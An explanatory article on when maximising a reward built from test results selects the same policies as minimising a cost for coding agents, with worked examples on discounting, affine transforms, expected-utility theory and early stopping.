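# Rewards built from test results, and when maximising them is the same as minimising a cost

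## What are a reward, a cost and a test result?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Optimal control, an older branch of engineering, works on much the same problem, but the engineer assigns a cost to each step a system takes and looks for the way of steering it that gives the lowest total. Coding agents are language models that write a program, run tests on it and try again when it fails. A developer can tell such an agent to maximise a reward computed from the test results, or to minimise a cost for failing them. These two instructions are often equivalent, but some ordinary rewards select different behaviour from the cost they seem to mirror, and exact definitions are needed to tell the cases apart.

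### An agent with three attempts

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and ten tests check the function. In each attempt, the agent submits a program and the tests run on it. The budget, T, is the largest number of attempts the developer allows, which here is 3. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) used the same budget for a small language model on a local machine, with a controller that chose which past failures and reusable pieces of code to put into the next prompt. On three hard tasks, each repeated three times, the model with the controller passed in eight of nine runs, while a baseline that only refined its own earlier answers passed in none. Nine runs is a small sample, but the loop is typical of coding agents.

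The standard description of such a loop is a Markov decision process, and its vocabulary comes mostly from the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The state is the information on which the agent decides, and it has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For a coding agent that means the whole history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, define it as the original request together with every program submitted so far and the feedback on each. The action is what the agent does next, here the submission of a complete program. (Iscan's system counts the choice of material for the prompt as part of the action too, since the language model itself never changes.)

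A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing the agent's action in each situation. Sutton and Barto define it as a probability for each action in each state. This definition suits language models because the same prompt can produce a different program every time. A run ends in a terminal state, after which there is no more reward or cost. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the agent reaches a terminal state by passing the whole test suite or using up the budget.

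### The two objectives

The simplest cost for this loop is the acceptance cost, which is 1 for an attempt that the tests do not accept and 0 for one that they do. The simplest reward is the binary reward, 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Both objectives also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward or cost is multiplied once more. Number the attempts 0, 1 and 2, and write C₀, C₁, C₂ for their costs and r₀, r₁, r₂ for their rewards. The total cost and the return of a run are then

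total cost = C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂

In an example run with γ = 0.9, the agent first forgets a bracket, then mishandles lists of even length, then writes the function correctly.

| Attempt | Test result | Weight | Acceptance cost | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Syntax error, 0 of 10 tests passed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Wrong output, 6 of 10 passed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Accepted, 10 of 10 passed | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

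The total cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9, and the return is 0 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.81. Some papers start discounting one step earlier. For example, the objective in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) multiplies even the first attempt's reward by γ, which would make the return of this run 0.729. This is harmless because it shrinks every return by the same factor.

One run is a matter of luck, so the objectives concern averages over all the runs a policy might produce. With E for the expected value and π for the policy, the two instructions to the agent read

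minimise over π: E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂]

maximise over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂]

with one term for each attempt in the budget, and with zeros for attempts that the agent never makes because the run is already over. Consider a policy that passes with probability 0.6 on any attempt, whatever happened before. It fails the first attempt with probability 0.4, the first two with probability 0.16 and all three with probability 0.064, so its expected total cost is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.81 × 0.064, or about 0.60. Its first pass comes on attempt 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.6, 0.24 or 0.096, which gives an expected return of about 0.89.

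A policy is optimal if, from every state, its expected return is at least as high as any other policy's, or its expected total cost is at least as low when the aim is to minimise a cost. More than one policy can be optimal.

### Why engineers write costs

The signs differ partly because the numbers have different origins. Engineers usually minimise physical quantities such as time, energy, distance or money, as Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. Reinforcement learning instead took its picture from biology, with an agent conditioned by rewards like one of Pavlov's dogs. Georgiev and colleagues think designers who adopt the biological picture are tempted to invent rewards to "motivate" a machine, and they prefer costs that correspond to something measurable.

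Control theory also has a technical reason for using costs. Its usual task is to bring a system to a target and hold it there. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that the cost is normally zero at the target and positive elsewhere. In a textbook case, the cost is the squared distance from the target plus the squared effort of the controls. Under the best policy, and without random disturbances, the total remaining cost falls at each step by the cost of that step. The remaining cost can therefore measure how far the system is from the target, and because it never rises, it also proves that the system is stable. A reward with an arbitrary zero point can't be used this way directly.

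Either field can use the other's convention. Sutton and Barto model a hole of golf with a reward of −1 for each stroke, which is effectively a cost. Some work that spans both fields translates between their terms. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) equates the reward of a stage with the negative of its cost, and a table in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) matches the return with the negative of the accumulated cost. A coding agent can be described in either field's terms. Its target is a program that the tests accept, and Iscan defines the set of programs with zero acceptance cost as the place where a run should end. But the controller in the same system learns from a reward that contains much more than the negative of the acceptance cost, and the additional parts come from the test report.

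### What a test run reports

A test run gives more information than whether the code passed. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training models over several attempts, separates a score, such as the proportion of tests passed, from descriptive feedback, such as failing cases, compiler errors and timeout messages. The agent receives the feedback as part of its next state. The designer chooses what the reward measures, which can include whether the code passed, the number of tests passed, the kind of failure and the time taken.

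The pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the total number of tests. If the reward is the pass rate, the median run above has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.35 instead of 0.81, because the second attempt now receives a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.

An attempt can fail in several ways. The model may reply with an explanation instead of a program, or with code in a form that the surrounding software cannot extract. Iscan's system records either case as an extraction failure and still counts the attempt. Programming contests have long had names for the other kinds of failure. The instructions for ICPCHK, a Hong Kong contest for university teams, distinguish a compiler error, where the submission never ran, from a run error, where the program crashed before completing (because of a division by zero, for example), and from a wrong answer, which includes printing nothing.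 In a language like Python, a missing bracket is equivalent to a compiler error.

In the contest's reports, exceeding the time limit on at least one test is one more kind of failure. Iscan's system also records the running time as a number, so its reports on two programs with the same verdict can still differ.

Test designers may also hide some tests from the agent. In *COBALT* (2026), another training method, the agent receives one failing test from a public set after each attempt, but its reward is its pass rate on hidden tests. The reward can then depend on things the agent cannot directly observe.

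### Full suites and fail-fast sequences

A count of passed tests means different things depending on whether all the tests ran. Wang and colleagues run every program against the full suite and record a separate pass or fail for each test. A fail-fast sequence stops at the first failure. In pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, the option -x stops the run after the first failure and --maxfail=2 stops it after the second, according to the documentation page *How to handle test failures*. Contest judging can work in the same way. At ICPCHK, the verdict on an incorrect submission is the first error discovered.

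Suppose a median function fails only the third of the ten tests. A full run gives nine passes, and a fail-fast run gives two. A much worse function that fails the third test and every later one gets two passes from either run. If the first function's failing test had come last, its fail-fast count would have been nine. The fail-fast count therefore depends on the order of the tests, and it measures how far the program got before its first failure rather than how much of the program works.

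Measuring how far a program gets through a sequence of checks makes sense when the checks are in a logical order. Iscan's sequence has six checks: syntax, undefined names, the required interface, import, running without a crash, and correct behaviour. A program with a syntax error cannot be imported or behave correctly, so there is little point in running the later checks. Iscan also defines a cost based on how far the program gets, equal to 1 minus the share of checks passed among those reached. This cost is 1 for a program that fails the first check, 1/2 for one that fails the second, and 1/6 for one that fails only the sixth, while the acceptance cost is 1 for all three.

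### What "equivalent" can mean

Iscan writes the cost objective and the reward objective side by side and states that they are equivalent only when the reward is a decreasing affine transform of the cost. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what an affine transform is and what "equivalent" means here.

An affine transform multiplies a number by one constant and adds another. Fahrenheit temperature is an affine transform of Celsius temperature, F = 1.8C + 32. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps both single days and averages in the same order. Suppose half the days in one town reach 10 °C and half reach 30 °C, while every day in a second town reaches 21 °C. The averages are 20 °C and 21 °C, or 68 °F and 69.8 °F, so the second town is warmer on both scales. Squaring these Celsius readings would also keep single days in order, but the averages would become 500 and 441, so the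 first town would have the higher average. The order of averages matters here because both objectives are averages over runs.

A decreasing affine transform multiplies by a negative number and then adds a constant. The temperature scale Anders Celsius proposed in 1742 is a decreasing affine transform of today's Celsius scale. Water boiled at 0 and froze at 100, so hotter days had lower readings. A reward that is a decreasing affine transform of a cost C has the form r = b − aC, where a is positive and b is any constant. The binary reward is 1 minus the acceptance cost, so a = 1 and b = 1.

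In the weakest useful sense, two scoring rules are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Suppose an agent has one attempt and can write program A, which passes all ten tests, program B, which passes nine, or program C, which passes none. The binary reward gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the pass rate gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. Always submitting A is optimal under both rules, but they rank other policies differently. Tossing a coin between A and C has an expected score of 0.5 under either rule, while always submitting B scores 0 under the binary reward and 0.9 under the pass rate. If the agent cannot write A reliably and has to choose between the coin toss and B, partial credit can mislead it into choosing B, which never passes all the tests.

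A stronger sense requires the same ranking of all policies, the mediocre ones included. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat both relations formally and note that the same ranking guarantees the same optimal policies, while the reverse fails, as it does with A, B and C. (To compare a reward with a cost, turn one of the rankings upside down.)

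In the strictest of the three senses, the second return is an affine transform of the first, meaning that for every run it equals a positive constant times the first return, plus a constant. For a cost, the multiplier is negative. Equal rankings of policies do not imply this. Suppose the test server is fast half the time, regardless of what the agent submits, and the developer adds 0.5 to the reward when it is fast and subtracts 0.5 when it is slow. Every policy's expected return is unchanged, so the ranking is unchanged too. But two accepted programs that both received a reward of 1 before may now receive 1.5 and 0.5, and an affine transform cannot map the same number to two different ones.

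Skalse and Abate prove that this strictest sense holds exactly when the two rules give the same preferences between all probability distributions over runs with the same starting point, including distributions that no policy could bring about, such as a server that is always fast. Their proof compares each run with a gamble between the worst run and the best. For some probability p of the best run, the first rule ranks the gamble and the run equally. If the second rule gives the same preferences, it must also rank them equally at that p, so p and the second rule's returns for the worst and best runs determine its return for this run. The result extends to sequences of decisions the known fact that positive affine transforms are the only transforms that preserve preferences between lotteries. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also uses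 this fact.

Iscan's condition, however, applies to the reward for a single attempt, while the strictest sense applies to the return of a whole run. When a run can stop early, meeting Iscan's condition does not guarantee that the strictest sense is met.

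## When does maximising reward select the same policy as minimising cost?

The comparison is simplest when every run has the same length. Suppose the agent submits exactly T programs, whatever the test results, and the developer adds up the costs or rewards of all of them. If the reward is a decreasing affine function of the cost, maximising the reward always selects the same policies as minimising the cost. Whether this can hold for other rewards depends on how many values the cost can take and on what else the reward measures. Most coding agents stop once a program passes, which complicates the result.

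### The proof for runs of fixed length

Let the reward for attempt t be b − aCₜ, with a positive and with the same a and b on every attempt. Substituting this into the return and collecting the terms that contain b gives

return = b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) − a × total cost

The bracket is a geometric series. When γ is below 1 it equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so

return = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) − a × total cost

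At γ = 1 the fraction becomes 0/0, but the series then consists of T ones, and the constant is simply bT.

This equation holds for every run, so it also holds for averages over runs. If one policy's expected total cost is lower than another's by some amount, its expected return is higher by *a* times that amount. The two objectives therefore rank all policies in the same order.

An optimal policy must also be best from every state, including those in the middle of a run. An agent that has used t attempts has T − t left under any policy, so the same proof applies with T − t in place of T. The constant now depends on t, but it is still the same for all policies.

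With the acceptance cost and the binary reward, a and b are both 1. For three attempts and γ = 0.9, the constant is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The median run in the previous section used all three attempts, and its total cost of 1.9 and return of 0.81 add up to 2.71. An agent that always submits three programs, each with a 0.6 chance of passing, has an expected total cost of 0.4 × 2.71 = 1.084 and an expected return of 0.6 × 2.71 = 1.626. If the chance of passing rises to 0.7, the expected cost falls by 0.271 to 0.813, and the expected return rises by the same amount to 1.897.

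The developer can choose a and b for convenience. For example, the reward r in Iscan's controller lies between −1 and 1, but some learning rules need a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as a degree of success. Iscan gives those rules (r + 1)/2 instead. This is an affine transform with a positive multiplier, so it doesn't change which policy is best when runs have a fixed length.

The constant b drops out because every policy collects the same total from it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a more general version of this argument. Adding an extra reward F to an existing reward R preserves the ranking of policies for every possible R exactly when all policies have the same expected return under F alone. If they do, F changes every policy's score by the same amount. For the converse, let R be zero everywhere, so that all policies tie. If adding F preserves the ranking, they must still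 tie when F is the only reward. The same argument works for preserving only the set of optimal policies, because every policy is optimal when R is zero. An F that preserves the optimal policies for every R therefore also preserves the whole ranking.

### Two readings of "only when"

Iscan does not prove that the two objectives are equivalent "only when" the reward has the affine form, and the claim is mainly a caution. In PYTHALAB-MERA, the cost objective organises the design. The learning rules use a reward that Iscan built for practical use, and the software is not designed to solve the cost problem exactly.

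The sentence could mean that the affine form is sufficient, so that maximising any reward of this form is equivalent to minimising the cost. The proof above establishes this for runs of fixed length. The sentence could also mean that the affine form is necessary, so that no other reward is equivalent to the cost. This second claim is the literal meaning of "only when", and it needs more qualification.

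### Why the order of the costs is not enough

If the agent has one attempt and knows exactly how each program will score, any decreasing transform of cost can serve as the reward. Such a transform gives a lower reward to every higher cost, so the program with the lowest cost has the highest reward.

When the agent is uncertain, both the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them matter. In the previous section's temperature example, squaring the Celsius readings kept individual days in the same order but changed which town had the higher average.

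The same thing can happen with test results. Let x be the pass rate of a program, let the cost be 1 − x, and let the reward be x². The reward falls whenever the cost rises. The training method RefineRL also uses a squared score. Suppose the agent has one attempt and must choose between two programs. Program X is certain to pass 60% of the tests. Program Y relies on a guess about what the user meant, and is equally likely to pass all of the tests or 10% of them.

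| | Possible pass rates | Expected cost, 1 − x | Expected reward, x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 for certain | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Y | 1 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.505 |

An agent submits X if it minimises the cost and Y if it maximises the reward. The two objectives have different optimal policies, so they are not equivalent even in the weakest sense.

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Y has a lower average pass rate than X, 0.55 against 0.6, but its variance is 0.2025 and X's is zero. The squared reward therefore favours taking risks. A square-root reward would instead favour programs with predictable results.

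Economists have used the squared function to produce this effect on purpose. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, describe a procedure in which participants earn tokens that determine their chance of winning a prize. In their illustration, f tokens give a chance of (f/2)². One token for certain gives a chance of 0.25, while a coin toss between no tokens and two gives a chance of 0.5, so gambling makes winning more likely. When choosing between two bets with the same expected number of tokens, participants whose rule for converting tokens into chances favoured risk nearly always took the riskier bet.

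Let p be the probability that Y passes all the tests. Minimising the cost selects Y when p is above 5/9 (about 0.56), while maximising the squared reward selects Y when p is above about 0.35. They therefore select different programs only when p is between these two values. A developer who tries out the reward on a few tasks could easily miss the difference.

Summing rewards or costs over several attempts can cause the same reversal without any uncertainty. Suppose the agent makes two attempts, with γ = 1, and can either score 0.6 on both or score 1 on one and 0.1 on the other. The total costs are 0.8 and 0.9, while the total squared rewards are 0.72 and 1.01, so minimising cost selects the first option and maximising squared reward selects the second. These totals are twice the numbers in the table, because a sum over two attempts gives the two scores equal weight, as does an average over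 two equally likely outcomes.

A related problem arises when developers learn a reward from people's comparisons of runs. If the data record only which of two runs is better, they don't show how much better it is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that such data are not enough to find the best policy in an environment that involves chance.

### Why the affine form is the only safe one

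The general result comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of choice under risk in the 1940s. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
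- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. They also proved that the preferences fix this utility up to a positive affine transform, the fact about lotteries mentioned in the previous section.

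An agent that minimises an expected cost C is maximising the expected value of −C, so −C is a utility function for its preferences. Any other utility function for the same preferences must have the form b − aC with a > 0, which is Iscan's condition.

When costs lie between 0 and 1, the comparison with a gamble from the previous section gives the formula directly. The cost objective is indifferent between a program that is certain to cost c and a gamble that costs 1 with probability c and 0 otherwise. Let g(c) be the reward for a cost of c. If the reward objective is to be indifferent as well, then

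g(c) = (1 − c)g(0) + c g(1) = g(0) − [g(0) − g(1)]c

This is b − aC with b = g(0) and a = g(0) − g(1), where a is positive because the reward is decreasing. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves the general case in the same way and also covers outcomes better or worse than the two reference outcomes. The squared reward does not satisfy the equation, because at a cost of 0.4 the reward is 0.36 and the equation requires 0.6.

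Philosophers and economists still argue about whether the axioms are right for people. Independence is especially controversial because many apparently sensible people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. That dispute doesn't affect this argument, because the objective here is defined as an expected value and so satisfies all four axioms.

The range of gambles the agent may face does matter. The theorem concerns preferences over every mixture of the available lotteries, but a particular coding task offers only the programs the agent can write. If Y passed all the tests with probability 0.7, for instance, the cost and the squared reward would both select it. A reward that depends only on the cost therefore needs the affine form to agree with the cost on every possible task, though another decreasing reward may happen to work on a single task.

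Denti also proves that if one set of expected-utility preferences over lotteries is coarser than another, meaning that it may treat unequal options as ties but never reverses a preference, then the two are identical or the coarser one is indifferent between all options. With such preferences, a developer therefore cannot compromise on a reward that ties only some of the options the cost distinguishes and ranks the rest as the cost does.

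This explains why the binary reward and the pass rate ranked the coin toss and program B differently in the previous section. The binary reward gives all pass rates below 1 the same value but does not value all options equally, so it must reverse a preference somewhere. It also ranks Y above X, with expected binary rewards of 0.5 and 0. The squared reward ranks them the same way, but the cost ranks X higher. Which ranking is right depends on whether a program that passes 60% of the tests is of any use to the user.

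### Costs with only two values

The acceptance cost C avoids these difficulties because it is always either 0 or 1. Any two points lie on a straight line, so every decreasing function of a two-valued cost is affine. If a developer assigns a reward of 10 to an accepted program and −3 to a rejected one, the reward is 10 − 13C. In general, the reward is b − aC, where b is the reward for acceptance and a is the difference between the two rewards. Squaring the binary reward leaves it unchanged, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0.

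The lottery procedure that Berg and colleagues describe relies on the same fact. With only two prizes, expected utility is a linear function of the chance of winning the better one, regardless of how a participant feels about money. A participant who maximises expected utility therefore maximises that chance. For a coding agent with one attempt, maximising any such two-valued reward means maximising the probability that the program passes the tests.

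The cost of each attempt has to be two-valued, and the reward has to be computed separately for each attempt. The total cost of a run usually takes more than two values, and applying a nonlinear function to that total can create a mismatch again. Suppose the agent makes two attempts and γ = 1. One policy always gets exactly one program accepted, and another gets both or neither accepted with equal probability. Both have an expected total cost of 1. If the reward is the square of the number of accepted programs, computed at the end of the run, their expected rewards are 1 and 2, respectively.

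In runs of fixed length, then, a decreasing reward computed from the cost of each attempt can select a different policy only if that cost has at least three levels. Iscan's paper has such a cost, based on how far a program gets through the six checks. If no check is skipped, a program that fails at check k has passed k − 1 checks and has a cost of C = 1/k. The learning reward gives a failed program partial credit proportional to the number of checks passed, which is 1/C − 1, rather than using the cost directly. This credit falls as the cost rises, but it isn't an affine function of the cost.

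That difference is large enough to change the choice between a program that is certain to fail at the third check and one that is equally likely to fail at the first or the sixth.

| | Expected cost | Expected number of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at check 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Fails at check 1 or 6, equally likely | 0.58 | 2.5 |

The cost favours the first program and partial credit on its own favours the second, even though both measures record progress through the same checks and rank single failed programs in the same order. Iscan describes the cost as a diagnostic, so the system does not have to minimise it, but a developer would be wrong to treat the cost and partial credit as interchangeable.

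### Rewards that measure something besides the cost

Even with a two-valued cost, maximising reward and minimising cost can select different policies if the reward also depends on something else. Suppose the agent has one attempt and the developer adds 0.1 to the binary reward when the code contains comments. One policy writes no comments and passes with probability 0.6. Another always writes comments and passes with probability 0.55. Their expected acceptance costs are 0.4 and 0.45, but their expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.65, so maximising reward selects the second policy even though the first has the lower expected cost.

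Some additional terms, however, leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so "only when" is not literally true. Iscan's reward subtracts a penalty proportional to the attempt number. Suppose a simpler reward contains only the binary reward and this penalty, set at 0.1 times the attempt number. A failure on attempt 0 then receives 0 and a failure on attempt 2 receives −0.2, although both have an acceptance cost of 1, so no single formula b − aC can produce both rewards. But if every run has three attempts and γ = 0.9, every policy has a total discounted penalty of 0.09 + 0.162 = 0.252, and the ranking is the same as under the acceptance cost.

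The bonus for a fast test server in the previous section was harmless for a different reason. It averaged zero whatever the agent submitted. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. A developer can multiply the reward by a positive constant, move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, or add potential-based shaping, a form of credit for progress that cancels out over a run.

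## Does it matter that the run stops when the tests pass?

When a run stops at the first accepted program, an agent that passes early makes fewer attempts than one that passes late. If the reward for each attempt contains a constant b, the agent that passes early also receives that constant fewer times. The constant made no difference in runs of fixed length, but here it can change which policy is best, even when the reward for every attempt has the form b − aC.

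### What the constant adds to a run

Let N be the number of attempts the agent actually makes. The constant then adds

b + γb + … + γ^(N−1)b = b(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or simply bN when γ = 1. This is the fixed-length formula with N in place of T. The developer chooses T, but N depends on the policy. A positive constant therefore favours policies that make runs long, and a negative one favours policies that make them short.

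Sutton and Barto cover this in exercises 3.15 and 3.16 of the published edition. Exercise 3.15 is to prove that, in a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). Exercise 3.16 is to decide whether adding the constant would also leave a task that ends, such as running a maze, unchanged. It generally would not. According to the book, designers often give a maze robot −1 for each step before it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly. Adding 2 to each of those rewards gives the robot +1 per step, so it does best by staying in the maze. A reward of +1 per step is sensible in the book's pole-balancing example, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for as long as possible.

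*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the run. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. Although the rewards differ only by a constant of 2, the best policy is to continue until the time limit in the first version and to finish immediately in the second. If every run had the same length, all policies would earn the same total reward within each version.

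A developer can easily make this change without noticing. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* starts with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 at all other times, then subtracts 1 from every reward. In theory, the agent should now also receive −1 on every step after the goal, forever. If the software ends the run at the goal, the agent never receives those later penalties. This in effect sets them to 0, so the agent is now optimising a different objective, which makes it hurry. For a coding agent, subtracting 1 from the binary reward gives the negative of the acceptance cost, so a developer who converts one into the other can make the same mistake. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) state the general rule in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* that a common offset is legitimate only when the task continues without end, because it changes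 the underlying problem in a task with separate runs.

### Two policies and three attempts

Suppose the budget is 3, the run stops at the first accepted program, and the reward is 1 minus the acceptance cost. Policy X sticks to one interpretation of the user's request. It passes on its first attempt with probability 0.6 and otherwise never passes. Policy Y uses its first two attempts on programs that fail but reveal how the tests behave, then passes on the third with probability 0.9.

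When γ = 1, X's expected total cost is 1.2, because it has no failed attempts with probability 0.6 and three with probability 0.4. Y's is 2.1, because it always fails twice and fails a third time with probability 0.1. X is better on cost, but Y is better on expected return, which is the probability of passing (0.6 for X and 0.9 for Y). The two objectives select different policies even though the reward is a decreasing affine transform of the cost on every attempt, as Iscan's condition requires.

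The constant accounts for the whole reversal. X makes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 attempts on average, so its return is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. Y always makes three, so its return is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. Y's cost is 0.9 higher, but Y receives the constant 1.2 more times on average.

With γ = 1 there is a simple way to see what b does. The number of failed attempts in a run equals the number of attempts, minus one if the run ends in a pass. For a reward of b − C this gives

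expected return = probability of passing − (1 − b) × expected number of attempts

So each attempt carries a penalty of 1 − b. At b = 0 the penalty is 1, and the return is the negative of the total cost. At b = 1 there is no penalty, and only the chance of passing counts. Y's chance of passing is 0.3 higher, but it makes 1.2 more attempts, so it has the higher return when the penalty is below 0.25, that is, when b is above 0.75.

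If b is above 1, each failure adds to the agent's return. With b = 2, an accepted program earns 2 and a rejected one earns 1. An agent that passes at once has a return of 2, one that never passes has a return of 3, and one that fails twice on purpose before passing has a return of 4. A developer is unlikely to choose b = 2, but rewards for different kinds of failure could have a similar effect. *AgentConductor* (2026), a system in which several language models work together on programming problems, assigns a reward or penalty to each turn according to whether the code passed and which type of error occurred. It adds these up with a discount factor, and a pass also ends the run. In a design like that, giving any type of error a positive reward would reward the agent for not having finished.

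### How discounting changes the comparison

Discounting makes Y's late success less valuable, and at some point the two objectives agree again.

| Discount factor | Total cost of X | Total cost of Y | Return of X | Return of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.084 | 1.981 | 0.6 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.525 | 0.6 | 0.225 |

With three attempts, X has the lower total cost at every discount factor, but Y has the higher return when 0.9γ² > 0.6, which is when γ is above about 0.82.

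Discount factors in actual use can lie well above that. Wang and colleagues multiply their reward for a passing run by γ once for every attempt made, in order to favour runs that succeed sooner, and they set γ to 0.95 with a budget of four. Under that part of their reward X would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and Y about 0.77. Total cost with the same discount factor and budget would still favour X, at about 1.48 against 2.13, if Y has no chance of passing on the fourth attempt. A discount of 5% per attempt does reward speed, but far less than a cost of 1 per failed attempt does. (The full method also gives credit for individual tests, which this comparison leaves out.)

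An identity connects the two objectives exactly. If a run first passes on attempt k, counting from 0, then its binary return is γ^k. Its total cost is 1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1), which equals (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), or (1 − return)/(1 − γ). If the run never passes, the return is 0 and the total cost is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Averaging over both kinds of run gives, for γ below 1,

total cost = (1 − return − γ^T × probability of never passing)/(1 − γ)

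where the cost and the return are now expected values. For X at γ = 0.9, the last term in the bracket is 0.729 × 0.4 = 0.2916, and (1 − 0.6 − 0.2916)/0.1 = 1.084, as in the table. For Y the term is only 0.0729, and the cost comes to 1.981.

Without that term, the total cost would be a decreasing affine transform of the return, and the two rankings would always match. The term lowers the total cost of policies that often fail completely, because a run that never passes stops accumulating costs when its budget of T attempts runs out, even though the program is no better than it was.

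If the number of attempts is unlimited and γ is below 1, γ^T shrinks to zero and the two objectives coincide. At γ = 0.9, the total cost would be 0.4/0.1 = 4 for X and 0.271/0.1 = 2.71 for Y, so both objectives select Y. At γ = 0.5, the costs would be 0.8 and 1.55, so both select X.

With a fixed budget, the cost and the return differ most in meaning as γ approaches 1. The total cost becomes the expected number of failed attempts, while the return becomes the probability of passing within the budget, so an early pass earns the same as a late one. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and finds that the robot shows no improvement. One explanation is that a robot that always escapes eventually already has the highest possible return, however long it wanders.

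### The budget sets the price of never passing

Whether X or Y is better depends on how bad it is to end up with no working program. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study this question for planning problems in general. They call a state from which the goal can't be reached a dead end, and X enters one as soon as its first attempt fails.

Their example of a dead end with a limited penalty is missing a concert in another city. A private jet will almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. An ordinary flight with a connection is cheap, but the traveller may miss the connection. Since missing the concert only wastes the ticket, a rational traveller takes the ordinary flight. For an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end can mean death, they propose a different rule, which is to maximise the probability of success first and then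 minimise the cost among the plans that achieve that maximum. They also show that if the penalty for a dead end is high enough, minimising the expected cost gives a policy that satisfies the Everest rule as well.

For a coding agent that minimises total cost, the budget acts as this penalty, because at γ = 1 a run that never passes fails every attempt and costs T. Suppose the developer raises the budget, but X still never passes after a first failure and Y still never passes after a third. X's expected cost is then 0.4T and Y's is 1.8 + 0.1T.

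| Budget | Total cost of X | Total cost of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The policies tie at a budget of six attempts. Above that, minimising cost selects Y, while maximising the return selects Y at every budget in the table. With γ = 0.9, the switch to Y happens between budgets of eight and nine attempts. If a developer who minimises total cost raises the budget from three to ten, the agent gets more time, but the cost of complete failure also more than triples, which the developer may overlook.

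If the budget is unlimited and γ = 1, minimising expected cost can't rank X and Y, because both have some chance of never passing and so both have an infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues give this as the reason for needing another criterion. The discounted binary return still works for γ just below 1, and it behaves much like the Everest rule. A policy with a higher chance of passing gets a higher return if γ is close enough to 1, and between policies with the same chance, the one that passes sooner gets a higher return.

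Criteria that put the probability of success first can count costs in different ways. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that the Everest rule leaves out the cost of runs that never reach the goal, while a later criterion includes their cost up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. The choice matters only when the probabilities of success are tied. For example, it would matter to a developer comparing two agents that solve equally many tasks if one wastes much more computing time on the tasks it fails.

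### Removing the effect of the constant

The simplest fix is to set b = 0. The reward is then −a for a rejected program and 0 for an accepted one, so the return is −a times the total cost, however long the run is. The maze robot's reward of −1 per step already has this form.

A developer who wants to keep a positive constant b can also give it to the agent for each attempt left unused after a pass, so that the agent receives b exactly T times in every run. In the example with γ = 1, X now earns 1 for its accepted program and 2 for the two unused attempts. Its expected return is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is 3 − 1.2. Y never has an attempt left over, so its return is still 0.9, which is 3 − 2.1. X therefore ranks above Y, as it does under the cost.

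With discounting, the payment for each unused attempt needs the weight that the attempt would have had. If the developer pays everything in one sum with the last reward, the sum is

b(γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−N)) = bγ(1 − γ^(T−N))/(1 − γ)

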